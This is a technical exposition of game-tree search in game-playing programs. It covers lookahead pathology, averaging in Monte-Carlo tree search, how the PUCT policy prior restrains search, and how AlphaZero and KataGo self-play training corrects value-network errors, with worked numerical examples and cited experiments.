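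| How Black evaluates the moves | A false win among ten losing moves | Right choice when one of ten moves wins |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 40% | 77% |
| After White's replies, one refutation per losing move | 27% | 55% |
| After White's replies, three independent refutations | 0.09% | 64% |
| After White's replies, three refutations misjudged together | 30% | 54% |

In every case, the deeper search reduces the number of false wins but makes the choice of move worse. Minimax assumes that White plays the reply with the lowest value for Black, and the lowest of ten estimates is often too low. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse. The program mainly goes wrong by rejecting winning moves because of underestimates, not by exploiting its evaluator's overestimates.

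Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, give the same arithmetic for positions with two legal moves. With independent errors of 10 percent, looking one move ahead misjudges a position 1 percent of the time if both moves win for the player to move, 9 percent if one wins and 19 percent if neither does. Looking ahead raises the error above 10 percent only in positions where every move loses. Any game that both sides can win contains such positions, so they argue that deeper search must make evaluation less reliable in parts of every interesting game. They also built a version of minimax that tracks the expected error and uses the direct evaluation wherever searching would be less reliable. In an artificial game where minimax got worse with depth, this version made over 20 percent more correct decisions at a depth of seven moves.

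### Lookahead pathology

Researchers call it lookahead pathology when deeper search leads to worse decisions. They discovered it around 1980, while trying to explain why minimax worked so well. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) reprints Beal's early model, in which every position is a win or a loss, every position has the same number of moves, and the evaluator's errors are independent. He had hoped to calculate how much a search improves on direct evaluation, but the values the search returned were slightly less reliable than the direct ones.

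Dana Nau independently found the same effect and compared two artificial games to identify its cause. Both use a board of squares marked as wins or losses. One player cuts the board vertically into equal strips and keeps one, the other cuts what is left horizontally and keeps one, and the last square decides the game.

- **In a P-game,** named after Judea Pearl, who invented it, each square is random and independent of the others.
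- **In an N-game,** each move in the tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and the sum of the values along the path to a square decides whether it is a win. Neighbouring squares share most of their path, so they tend to have the same result.

The evaluator returned the share of the remaining squares that were favourable. For each setting, Nau generated 3,200 games and had the program choose between a winning move and a losing one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices seven moves from the end.

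| Search depth | P-game, 2 options per move | P-game, 5 options per move | N-game, 5 options per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 59.4 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 77.7 | 55.9 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With five options per move, deeper search in the P-game brought the program's share of correct choices closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing, until the search came within one move of the end and every choice was correct. In the N-game, which had the same moves and used the same evaluator, deeper search helped.

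Nau also proved that pathology must occur if a game has enough options per move and its evaluator meets certain conditions, one being that evaluations of positions at the same depth depend on each other only to a limited extent. As the depth increases, it becomes almost certain that all moves at the root receive the same top value, so the program has to choose at random.

According to Nau, Pearl calculated that avoiding this in a certain class of games requires the error to fall by more than half with each additional move of depth. Similarly, in the refutation example with one refutation per losing move, looking at White's replies improves the choice only if the error falls from 5 percent before them to about 2 percent or less after them. With a 1 percent error after the replies, the program chooses correctly 88 percent of the time, up from 77 percent with direct evaluation.

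### Why real games mostly escape

Pearl also found that pathology disappeared when he scattered finished games at random through the tree. He suggested that chess isn't pathological because a blunder can end the game quickly, which gives even a shallow search some nearly perfect evaluations.

Beal and Nau put more weight on the similarity of neighbouring positions. One move usually changes little in chess, so a player who is winning tends to still be winning after most moves. When Beal added this similarity to his model, deeper search improved the evaluations. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, Pearl accepted that strong enough similarity would stop deeper search from making evaluations worse, but doubted that chess has it, because a player can deliberately ruin almost any position in one move.

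The refutation example shows how much similarity can matter. Suppose Black has three winning moves instead of one, and each of the seven losing moves has three independent refutations. Black now chooses a winning move 91 percent of the time by direct evaluation and 95 percent of the time by looking at White's replies. Black may still fail to recognise one of the winning moves, but rarely misses all three.

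Similar positions also tend to share errors. In the refutation example, shared errors weakened the protection against false wins, but they also reduce the harm from looking at more replies. If an evaluator overrates or underrates all ten positions after White's replies together, the search gives the same result for the move as direct evaluation would. An error shared by all of Black's moves doesn't affect the choice between them, with or without a tree. Zuckerman and colleagues cite an experiment on king-and-rook against king endings in which the backed-up values could become less accurate with depth while the chosen moves improved, because the evaluator's bias was similar everywhere at the edge of the search.

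Real evaluators also return more than two values. In the refutation example, a program that finds no winning move has to guess, whereas a value network might score the moves at 0.48, 0.31 and 0.22, which still ranks them. In his thesis on pathology in search algorithms, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, Luštrek (2007) built a model with continuous values in which neighbouring positions were independent, and found no pathology. When he converted the values to wins and losses, he found that direct errors were larger higher up the tree. He concluded that the older models were wrong to assume the same error rate at every depth.

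The number of values an evaluator can return matters because minimax discards the extremes. Luštrek explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* (2008) that each level of minimax keeps one value from each group of siblings. If the evaluator has only a few possible values, soon only two are left, and the tree behaves like Beal's first model. This happens faster when there are more moves per position and more slowly when nearby positions are dependent.

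Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested these factors together. In their artificial trees, pathology was most likely with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbours and an evaluator with few distinct values. They also found it in real games, although they modified one of them for the experiment. Zuckerman and colleagues give the figures:

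- **In chess endings,** deeper search made the choice worse in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions, although it helped overall.
- **In Kalah,** a game in which players sow and capture seeds, deeper search made play worse throughout the game once there were enough moves per position. This was the modified game.
- **In the 8-puzzle,** in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order, 19.7 percent of positions were pathological.

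The chess result is compatible with Haque's tablebase tests, where search also did harm in a few positions but helped overall. Few moves win in the Go puzzles, so lookahead pathology might also explain why KataGo's strong network did worse on them with more search, but there were too few puzzles to tell.

### What averaging changes

In the refutation example, a single wrong evaluation could decide the value of a move. An AlphaZero-type search averages its evaluations, so a single error has less effect. Suppose the network gives a position 0.95 for Black when 0.20 would be accurate. The high score leads the search to visit the position more often and evaluate the positions that follow. If the network scores those at 0.20, the average falls to 0.28 after ten visits and 0.21 after a hundred. The search uses some of its visits on this position, but they correct the error.

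Averaging corrects a wrong evaluation only if the later evaluations are more accurate. If the network wrongly gives a position 0.95 and also gives 0.95 to the positions that follow, the average stays at 0.95. Averaging removes errors that differ from one position to the next, but not errors that the positions share.

Averaging also slows the response to a correct refutation, especially when a move already has many visits. Suppose a move averages 0.60 after 900 visits, and the search then finds a reply that reduces Black's chances to 0.10. Even if every further visit goes to that reply, the average takes 225 more visits to fall to 0.50. After 9,000 visits, it would take 2,250.

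Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that, for one class of games, MCTS can also get worse with more search, even with a perfect evaluator, if the search is forced to spread its visits evenly. They used UCT, an older selection rule that has no policy prior.

Averaging the evaluations of deeper positions can barely distinguish a correct move from a wrong one, even if the evaluator makes no errors. Suppose every position has ten moves and a winning player always has exactly one that keeps the win. After Black's move and White's reply, Black is winning in 100 percent of the positions below the correct move and 90 percent of those below a wrong one. After Black's next move, the figures are 10 and 9 percent, and after White's next reply, they are 91 and 90.9 percent. Minimax would distinguish the moves perfectly because it scores each position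 by the best move available to the player whose turn it is.

Normal MCTS returns more often to the replies that are good for White, so the average moves towards the minimax value. The proof requires an extreme setting, with an exploration constant of more than 300 for a search of only 100 positions, but Nguyen and Ramanujan often found pathology at much lower settings in their experiments.

These experiments used generated games with an adjustable critical rate, the chance that a move other than the designated best one throws away a win. The evaluations were drawn from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions, and the search examined up to 100,000 positions per move. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse move choices at every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it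 almost never happened. Alpha-beta search had a similar problem, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches to approximate true values. About 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9, so forgiving positions alone can't explain why chess avoids pathology. Their artificial games also differ from chess because they drew each evaluation independently, whereas a real evaluator gives related scores to related positions. The artificial games were 50 moves long, so the searches reached few finished games. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether MCTS shows pathology in real games.

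### Averaging or following the best line

An alternative to averaging is to follow the best line down the tree and use only the value at its end. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers compared the two in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, but they changed only the value network's training targets, and the search itself still averaged.

AlphaZero's training games include deliberately random moves, which distort the game results that its value network learns from. Willemsen and colleagues tried replacing the game result with the average value from the search, or with the network's value for the position at the end of the most visited line. The average is biased because it includes weak moves searched only for exploration. The end-of-line value avoids this bias but is noisier because it depends on a single evaluation.

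In the first test, a player earns 0.1 by walking right to the end of a corridor. Stepping up ends the game with 0, and stepping down ends it with −1. Exploring therefore usually loses more reward than it gains, which lowers the average result. After 40,000 training games, only the program trained on greedy values chose to walk right from every cell.

In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough, both replacements learned faster than AlphaZero's original method, with little difference between them. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that noise may matter more than bias in these games, or that they hadn't tuned the programs enough to reveal a difference. They also left open whether the optimizer's curse, also called the winner's curse, affects greedy values.

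### Slow escape from a misleading branch

Averaging can become extremely biased when the best result lies behind a series of poor ones. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a chain of decisions. At each step, the player can either stop and collect a reward or continue. In a chain of ten steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9, stopping one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0. Continuing all ten times gives 1.

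Early visits further down the chain all return less than stopping at once, so the average for continuing falls and the search keeps going back to the 0.9. To reach the final reward, the search has to continue at every step even though continuing has the lower average. The number of visits this takes is roughly squared with each step back towards the root.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extends the proof to AlphaZero's selection rule, with a prior that favours neither choice. For a chain of 20 steps, the paper's formula gives at least 2^256 visits, or about 10^77. The paper's own example gives a much larger number, which doesn't follow from the formula. Checking every position in a full tree of that depth, with two choices at each step, would take only about two million visits.

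Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to a search that never revisits finished games. The chain also has no opponent. Nguyen and Ramanujan point out that a win can't be hidden this way in a two-player game, because a winning strategy has to work against every reply and so leads to a very large number of won endings.

Milder cases can still occur in real games. In one chess ending, Haque's search soon abandoned a winning rook move and took tens of thousands of visits to settle on a winning move again.

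## How the policy network restrains the search

A tree search can correct an overrated position only by visiting it. The policy network reduces the need for such corrections because its priors help determine which moves the search examines and how soon.

### The PUCT rule

At each position on the way down the tree, an AlphaZero-type search follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

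- **Q** is the average of the evaluations found below the move so far, from the point of view of the player to move.
- **P** is the move's prior.
- **N** is the number of visits to all the moves from this position, and **n** is the number of visits to this one.
- **c** is a constant that the developers choose. A larger c gives the prior more influence.

The second term, the bonus, grows slowly while the search visits other moves and shrinks when the search visits this one. A move without visits has no average, so the program has to give it a starting value.

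Suppose Black can choose between A, B and C, with priors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The evaluations below A are all 0.50 and those below B are all 0.45. The network overrates C, evaluating the position after it at 0.70, but the next evaluation below C is 0.30. Untried moves start at 0.40, c is 1, and the search visits A first.

| Visits so far (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next visit |
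|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1, 0, 0) | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.450 | A |
| 7 (7, 0, 0) | 0.765 | 0.797 | 0.532 | B |
| 8 (7, 1, 0) | 0.783 | 0.662 | 0.541 | A |
| 28 (25, 3, 0) | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.665 | C |
| 29 (25, 3, 1) | 0.666 | 0.652 | 0.835 | C |
| 30 (25, 3, 2) | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.591 | A |

With equal priors, the search would have examined C by its third visit. The low prior delays this until the 29th visit. The overestimate then leads the search to visit C once more, C's average drops to 0.50, and the search goes back to A.

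After 29 visits, C has the highest average value, but a program that stopped there would still play A, because A has 25 visits and C has one. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain that their program, AlphaGo, played the most visited move because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values. AlphaGo was the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero and learned partly from human games. In matches, it searched for longer if the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed.

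The prior protects much less against an error that persists. If every evaluation below C were 0.70, C would overtake A after about 60 visits.

### A compromise between value and prior

PUCT was designed by hand, but it turns out to approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits the moves receive come close to the probabilities *y* that maximise

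Σ *y*(a) Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log( P(a) / *y*(a) ).

The first sum is the average value of a move drawn with probabilities *y*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *y* departs from the prior. It grows without limit as *y* gives a move with a positive prior less and less probability, so no such move drops out entirely. The factor λ sets the price of departing from the prior:

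λ = c√N / (M + N), where M is the number of legal moves.

The solution is

new probability = λ × P / (α − Q),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move to avoid dividing by zero. A move's share of visits is then (1 + n) / (M + N), and its PUCT score equals Q + λ × P / share. At the best compromise, all moves have the same score, α, because otherwise moving a little probability from a lower-scoring move to a higher-scoring one would improve the total. PUCT pushes the shares toward this compromise, since each visit goes to the move with the highest score and lowers that move's bonus.

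If the values stay fixed, each move's share of the visits is within (M − 1) / (M + N) of the exact solution, where M is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. For a chess position with 35 legal moves and 1,600 visits, that is about 2 percentage points. In a real search the values keep changing, so the shares can lag behind the exact solution.

In Grill and colleagues' formula, λ rises until the number of visits, N, equals the number of legal moves, then falls roughly as c/√N, although they describe it as falling with the number of visits.

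Suppose one move has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5, and a second has a prior of 0.01 and a value of 0.6. For each level of λ, the table gives the second move's probability and the number of visits at which λ has fallen to that level. AlphaGo used c = 5, with values between −1 and +1.

| λ | Probability of the second move | Visits, c = 1 | Visits, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | never this high | about 100 |
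| 0.05 | 51% | about 400 | about 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 90% | about 10,000 | about 250,000 |

If the 0.6 is an overestimate, then at c = 1 the prior keeps the program from playing the second move for only the first few hundred visits.

The formula also implies that, in a two-move position, a move with a small prior P must lead the other move in value by 2λ(1 − 2P), or close to 2λ, to get half the visits. A prior of 0.01 and a prior of 0.0001 therefore require almost the same lead, provided that the search already has a value for the move.

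A low prior mainly delays a move's first evaluation and does little to hold the move back once the search has found a high value for it. In the two-move example with c = 1, if the untried second move starts with a value of 0.5, equal to the first move's, the search tries it after about 100 visits. If it starts at 0, the search takes about 2,700 visits to try it. The second move then gets every visit for a long time and overtakes the first in visit count at about 5,400 total visits.

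### Why the restraint fades

With c = 1, a move with a low prior needs a value lead of about 0.2 at 100 visits, 0.02 at 10,000 and 0.0006 at 10 million. The value network's errors are often far larger than 0.0006, so at the largest budgets the prior can't stop an overrated move from being chosen at the root. If the search still chooses well, the evaluations deeper in the tree must have corrected the error. But they don't always correct it, and in a few chess endings Haque's searches replaced the policy's correct move with a wrong one.

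The prior's influence fades only at positions with many visits, and most positions in a large tree have few. When the root has had a million visits, a position ten moves deep may have had only five, all spent on moves with high priors. A large budget therefore weakens the restraint near the root but not at the edges of the tree, where the search reaches unfamiliar positions. The restraint there may reduce the number of bad evaluations that reach the root, but it can't remove an error on a line of natural-looking moves.

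### A search that looks only where the prior points

PUCT combines choosing which positions to examine with drawing a conclusion from their values. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, separate these steps and distribute the search budget by the priors alone. If a position has 1,001 simulations (their term for visits), it uses one for its own evaluation, and a move with a prior of 0.2 gets 200 of the remaining 1,000. Once the tree is complete, the method works upwards from the leaves and applies the closed-form solution at every position to weight the moves.

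They illustrate this with a small one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. With equal priors, averaging these two rewards would value going right at −0.5, so the program would go left. The closed form instead gives the reward of 2 a probability of 99.6 percent at the second choice. Going right is then worth about 1.98, and the program goes right 98.4 percent of the time.

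Because the tree doesn't depend on the values, the network can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. Running 1,024 simulations this way from a single Othello position took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for the usual search. When both methods ran 256 simulations, the new one lost by an average of four discs over 64 games. With twice as many simulations as its opponent, it won by 7.2 discs and was still much faster. Frankston and Howard think the usual search is better with equal numbers of simulations because it adapts to the values it finds. The disadvantage of not adapting was modest, but 64 games of Othello with a small network are limited evidence.

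The fixed distribution keeps the search away from strange positions. A position that can only be reached through three moves, each with a prior of 0.01, gets about one simulation in a million, however high its value. PUCT, by contrast, would keep returning to an overrated position once it had found one.

The conclusion is less certain because the closed form uses each move's value regardless of how many evaluations support it. Suppose a search runs 1,000 simulations from a position, and one move has a prior of 0.001, so it gets a single simulation. If that simulation evaluates the move at 0.95 and all the other moves are worth 0.50, the closed form at c = 1 gives the move a probability of 93 percent. A program that plays the most visited move would not choose this one after a single visit.

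Grill and colleagues consider this fast response an advantage, because a newly discovered good action affects the choice at once. They tested the exact solution in a reduced version of MuZero, mostly on Atari games and simulated robots. In Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than visit counts when both used five simulations per move, and about as well from 24 simulations onwards. So with few simulations, responding quickly to values helped more than it hurt in that game. These tasks have no opponent, and the experiments didn't measure how often the program chose overrated actions.

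### Does the prior only save computation?

A simpler explanation is that the prior helps by saving time. According to Silver and colleagues, a Go position has about 250 legal moves on average. Examining every move and every reply takes about 62,500 evaluations, while examining five moves and five replies to each takes 25. A program could instead choose which moves to search by evaluating the position after each legal move, but that takes about 250 passes through the value network, while the policy network needs only one pass. If the prior only saves time, a search without it would choose equally good moves given enough time. Under the restraint explanation, however, the extra time would also give that search more chances to find overrated positions.

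The best-known test of what each part contributes was done on AlphaGo, which evaluated positions with a value network and with rollouts, in which a fast, weak policy plays the game to the end. Silver and colleagues removed one evaluator or the other, and replaced the policy network with a much simpler "tree policy" based on local patterns. The Elo ratings are from games with five seconds per move.

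| Evaluation | With policy network | With tree policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 | 813 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 | 522 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 | 959 |

The policy network alone, without search, rated 1,517. A search with the value network and the tree policy rated only 138 points higher, which might suggest that the value network can't safely guide a search without a good policy network to restrain it.

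The comparison doesn't justify this conclusion, because it held thinking time constant. A weaker prior spreads the search over more moves, so in five seconds it looks less far ahead along the good ones. In another AlphaGo test, a larger policy network that averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69 percent of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when both played without search. When both were used inside the search, it won only 5 percent, because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long.

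The differences in the table also fit poorly with the idea that the policy network restrains the search. If the policy network mainly protected the search from the value network's errors, it should help most when the value network is the only evaluator, but it helped least there. This evidence isn't conclusive, because rollouts also make errors that a policy network could protect against. And the test never removed the prior completely, since the tree policy is itself a prior.

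A third result suggests that a stronger policy network can be a worse prior. Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on human moves, then improved it by self-play until it beat the original in over 80 percent of games. Yet AlphaGo played better with the original as its prior. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move. If restraining the search more strictly were always better, the narrower network would have been the better prior.

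Stockfish plays extremely well without a policy network, so a search can benefit from a larger budget without a learned prior. Stockfish's strength doesn't show how the prior works in a program that has one.

A more direct experiment would run a public KataGo network with the same prior for every legal move, and increase the search from a few hundred visits to many millions. It would use positions with known results and record the program's estimate of its chosen move and whether the move was correct. If the prior only saves computation, the search without it should make fewer mistakes as visits increase and eventually play as well as the search with it. If the prior also restrains the search, the mistakes should level off or increase while the estimates keep rising.

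A second version could build the tree with the normal priors and then play the move with the highest average value rather than the one with the most visits. Both programs would use the same evaluations, so any difference would come from how they choose the final move. Related tests give MuZero equal priors, but it also has to learn the rules, which adds a second source of error.

### Good moves that the prior hides

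A low prior holds back good moves that look unusual as well as overrated ones. In the two-move example, suppose the second move had a prior of 0.0001. If untried moves started with the same value as the first move, the search would take about 10,000 visits to try the second. If they started at 0, it would take about 25 million. Grill and colleagues' program starts untried moves at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, and they warn that the search needs a large budget to sample some moves even once.

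The policy network can also preserve an overestimate. If Black's move looks strong and the network gives White's only refutation a tiny prior, the search may never examine that refutation, in which case it keeps overrating Black's move.

The prior guides the search poorly when the situation differs from training. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a hole at one end, and then moved the holes. The search could plan with the new layout, but the policy and value networks had been trained on the old one.

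Standard AlphaZero did badly when the two holes swapped sides, even with a fairly large budget. Dropping the prior helped in some of the other layouts, where only one hole had moved, but performance remained far below what was possible. The value network also wrongly gave high values to squares next to a closed wall. Bumping into the wall left the program in place without a penalty. Each bump lowered the estimated value only by delaying the reward, which counts for 5 percent less with each step, so 14 bumps would roughly halve the estimate.

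Tamassia and Böhmer solved all the layouts, even with small search budgets, by combining three changes. They kept the relevant part of the tree between moves, blocked any line that returned to an earlier square, and set c to 0, which removes the prior and the exploration bonus from the selection rule. Without blocking those lines, the program almost never reached the goal in the swapped mazes. With the loops blocked, following the wrong values led the search deeper until it revealed the errors.

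In these mazes, a search that relied on the values alone did best, provided each further step gave it new information. This suggests that a search does not always need protection from its value network. The mazes are small, though, and have no opponent. In Go the rules stay the same, but a position can still be unlike those in the networks' training games, for instance when the board has a few pointless extra stones.

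### Giving uncertain evaluations less weight

The prior restrains a move before the search has evaluated it. Newer versions of KataGo also apply a restraint afterwards. The network estimates the likely size of the error in its own evaluation, and the search gives uncertain evaluations less weight in its averages.

Suppose a move has one evaluation of 0.95 and three of 0.50. The ordinary average is 0.61. If the network marks the 0.95 as uncertain and the search gives it a quarter of the normal weight, the average is 0.53. This weighting resembles the standard remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to shrink noisier estimates more. Unlike the prior's influence, its effect doesn't fade as visits accumulate, because it changes the averages themselves, which then count for more.

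The weights can help only if the network assigns high uncertainty to its wrong evaluations. A wrong evaluation with low uncertainty gets full weight, and so do the evaluations of the positions below it if they are also wrong and have equally low uncertainty.

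## How self-play training corrects the errors that search finds

The tree and the policy network can keep an overrated position from deciding a move, but they don't change the value network, so it makes the same error in the next game. Training does change the value network. If search steers a game into an overrated position and the program then loses, that loss becomes a training example that lowers the network's rating of the position.

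### The training loop

Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero with random weights and had it repeat four steps.

1. **Play a game.** The program plays both sides. Before each move, it runs a search with its current network and records π, the share of the visits that each move received. It picks its move according to these shares.
2. **Score the result.** At the end of the game, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
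3. **Store the positions.** Each position goes into a pool of recent examples with its visit shares and the result, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. **Update the network.** The program draws examples at random from the pool and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term compares the network's value *v* with the result of the game. The term summed over the moves *a* is smallest when the policy's probabilities *p* match the visit shares. The last term, with a small constant *c*, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual examples.

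The next games use the updated network. AlphaZero went through 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions.

The result of the game trains only the value, so the policy imitates the search even for the side that lost.

### Following one error

Suppose Black can move to a position that the network rates at +0.6 for Black, although White wins it with correct play. The network rates Black's best alternative at +0.2. Black's search sends most of its visits to the overrated position, so Black plays that move. White finds the refutation and wins, so the position's training target is −1. The squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and the update lowers the rating.

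The exact position may never come up again, but the network uses the same weights to rate similar positions, so the correction carries over to them. If each lost game moves the rating a tenth of the way towards −1, it falls from 0.6 to 0.44, then 0.30, then 0.17. After three losses, the alternative has the higher rating, at 0.2, and the search stops choosing the losing move.

During those three games, training raises the policy network's prior for the losing move, because Black's searches gave that move most of their visits. The prior falls again only after later searches have shifted their visits to other moves.

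The correction also stops before the rating is accurate. The position's rating is still 0.17 when it should be −1, but Black now avoids the position, so few further games will lower the rating. Self-play therefore mainly corrects overestimates that change the program's moves. Other errors can remain, which fits the finding by Grupen and colleagues that AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe perfectly even though its value network badly misjudged rarely visited positions.

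Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates, because the program plays the moves it overrates and learns from the results. If the network rates a winning move at −0.3, the search avoids it, and no game shows that it wins until some form of exploration leads the program to try it.

### How this resembles adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that a network gets wrong and train it on them with the right answers, for example to make an image classifier harder to fool. Self-play does much the same, but nobody has to recognise the errors. Black's search looks for positions that the network rates highly, some of which are overrated. White's search looks for replies that exploit the overrating, and the result of the game serves as the right answer in training.

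Wang and colleagues instead trained attackers against a fixed KataGo network. Each attacker learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.

An attacker trained against a fixed victim can specialise in a single weakness because the victim never changes. In self-play, training starts to correct a weakness once it starts losing games. The attacker also has its own network, which started from random weights and may not share the victim's errors. In self-play, Black and White use the same network, so if it overrates a black group, it also underrates White's attack on that group.

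Self-play can miss a weakness that a separate attacker finds with little computation. One attacker built by Wang and colleagues trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. The researchers had expected self-play to have already found the exploits that are easy to discover.

### Errors that neither side punishes

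In the traced example, White found the refutation. White won't always do so, because its search depends on the network that misjudged the position in the first place. The squared error is smallest when the rating equals the average result of the training games, and that average depends on how often White succeeds. Suppose Black wins whenever White misses the refutation:

| Games in which White finds the refutation | Average result for Black | True value for Black |
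|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | +0.6 | −1 |
| None | +1 | −1 |

If White finds the refutation in 20 percent of games, a rating of +0.6 matches the average self-play result, so training leaves it unchanged. If White never finds it, training raises the rating further.

White can sometimes punish an error without planning to. Black may build a group that cannot make two eyes, and White may surround it for other reasons. Once the group is down to a few liberties, White's search can find the capture even if the network misjudged the group thirty moves earlier. Training on the game result then corrects the network's ratings of the earlier positions too. Errors are most likely to survive when punishing them takes a long plan that the network gives White no reason to begin.

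### Positions without a game result

Search evaluates far more positions than the program plays. According to Wu, AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training, so only about one in 800 evaluated positions was labeled with a game result. The network's ratings of the others depend on what it learned from similar positions.

When the network overrates a position deep in the tree, the search keeps favouring moves that lead towards it, so the program often plays it eventually and the game's result can correct the error. But an error can also prevent the games that would correct it. Suppose Black has a good move, but the network wrongly rates one of White's replies as winning for White. Black avoids the move, so White never plays the reply and the error remains.

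*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes how a program got worse after a whole class of positions dropped out of its training data. The developer excluded the late part of long games and searched those positions less deeply, so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate the data. The program became bad at converting winning positions, so more games reached the move limit without a result. Those games used the value from a shallow search as the training target instead. The poor targets damaged the network further, which left still more games unfinished.

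At the worst point, 27 to 32 percent of games reached the limit, and 36 to 38 percent of the stored positions had a target from an unfinished game. The program recovered after the developer restored the endgames, used a full search to value unfinished games and made several other changes. Because the changes overlapped, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* could not measure how much each one helped. The failure still shows how much the loop depends on real results, because the network trained partly on its own mistakes when estimates replaced those results.

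### Cycles and convergence

A program that learns to beat itself doesn't necessarily become harder for others to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to beat itself by playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one, but the last is as easy to beat as the first.

Some programs test a new network before using it for self-play. AlphaGo Zero required it to win 55 percent of games against the best earlier version, and KataGo requires it to win at least half of 200 games against the current one. AlphaZero dropped the test. The test would not stop networks from cycling through strategies that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, because it compares each new network with only one earlier network.

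Wang and colleagues cite an argument that such cycles become rarer among strong players in games like Go. Their own results include one, in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and human amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle includes an opponent from outside KataGo's training, so it doesn't show that the training itself cycled through the same strategies.

Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In fictitious play, for example, each player plays the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep cycling through the moves, but each move's share of the total approaches one third. No opponent can expect to win more often than they lose against a player who chooses at random with those probabilities.

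AlphaZero meets few of the conditions for such a proof. Its opponent is the latest version of itself, a finite search doesn't find the best response, and the network can only approximate its training targets. It also learns from recent games rather than all of them. By the end of KataGo's main run, the training pool held about 22 million of the 241 million samples the run had produced, so the network could forget how to answer a strategy that neither side had used for a long time.

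For games like chess and Go, another method comes with a simpler guarantee. Value iteration gives every position a value and then repeatedly updates all of them by the rule

new value of a position = highest value of −V(next position) over all legal moves.

*V* is the old value from the point of view of the player to move, and the minus sign switches to the other player's point of view. Finished games keep the value the rules give them. The first round corrects all positions one move from the end, the second corrects those two moves from the end, and so on. If no game can last longer than *h* moves, all values are exact after at most *h* rounds, whatever the starting values were.

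The guarantee requires updating every position in each round, which is impossible in a game as large as Go. A program that updates only the positions it reaches can leave errors in other positions forever.

### Widening the range of positions

AlphaZero explores partly by adding noise to the policy prior at the root. KataGo does the same with the formula

prior used = 0.75 × network's prior + 0.25 × noise.

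The noise is a set of random shares that add up to 1, and a few moves usually get most of the total. A noise share of 0.4 raises a move's prior from 0.001 to 0.10, so the search will probably try it. But the search may drop a good move at once if its first evaluation is low.

Wu noticed this in informal tests and added forced visits. Once a root move has received a visit, KataGo gives it at least √(2 × prior × total visits). With a prior of 0.10 and 600 visits in total, that is about 11 visits. Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, so KataGo afterwards removes the forced visits from the policy's training target unless the search found the move good. A run without forced visits or this pruning took about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu didn't test a run without the noise.

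KataGo also varies its search budget, because the value and policy networks benefit from different budgets. Each game gives the value network only one result to learn from, so it learns best from many quick games. The policy network needs deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the policy's own predictions. KataGo searches a random quarter of moves with 600 visits and the rest with 100, later raising these numbers to 1,000 and 200. It trains only on positions that received the larger search.

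KataGo averages 225 visits per move at the start of training, so it can play about 2.7 times as many games as it could with 600 visits on every move. The short searches also run without noise, which makes the results less random. A run that didn't vary the number of visits took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. These comparisons lasted about two days each and measured only playing strength, so they don't show which errors disappeared from the value network.

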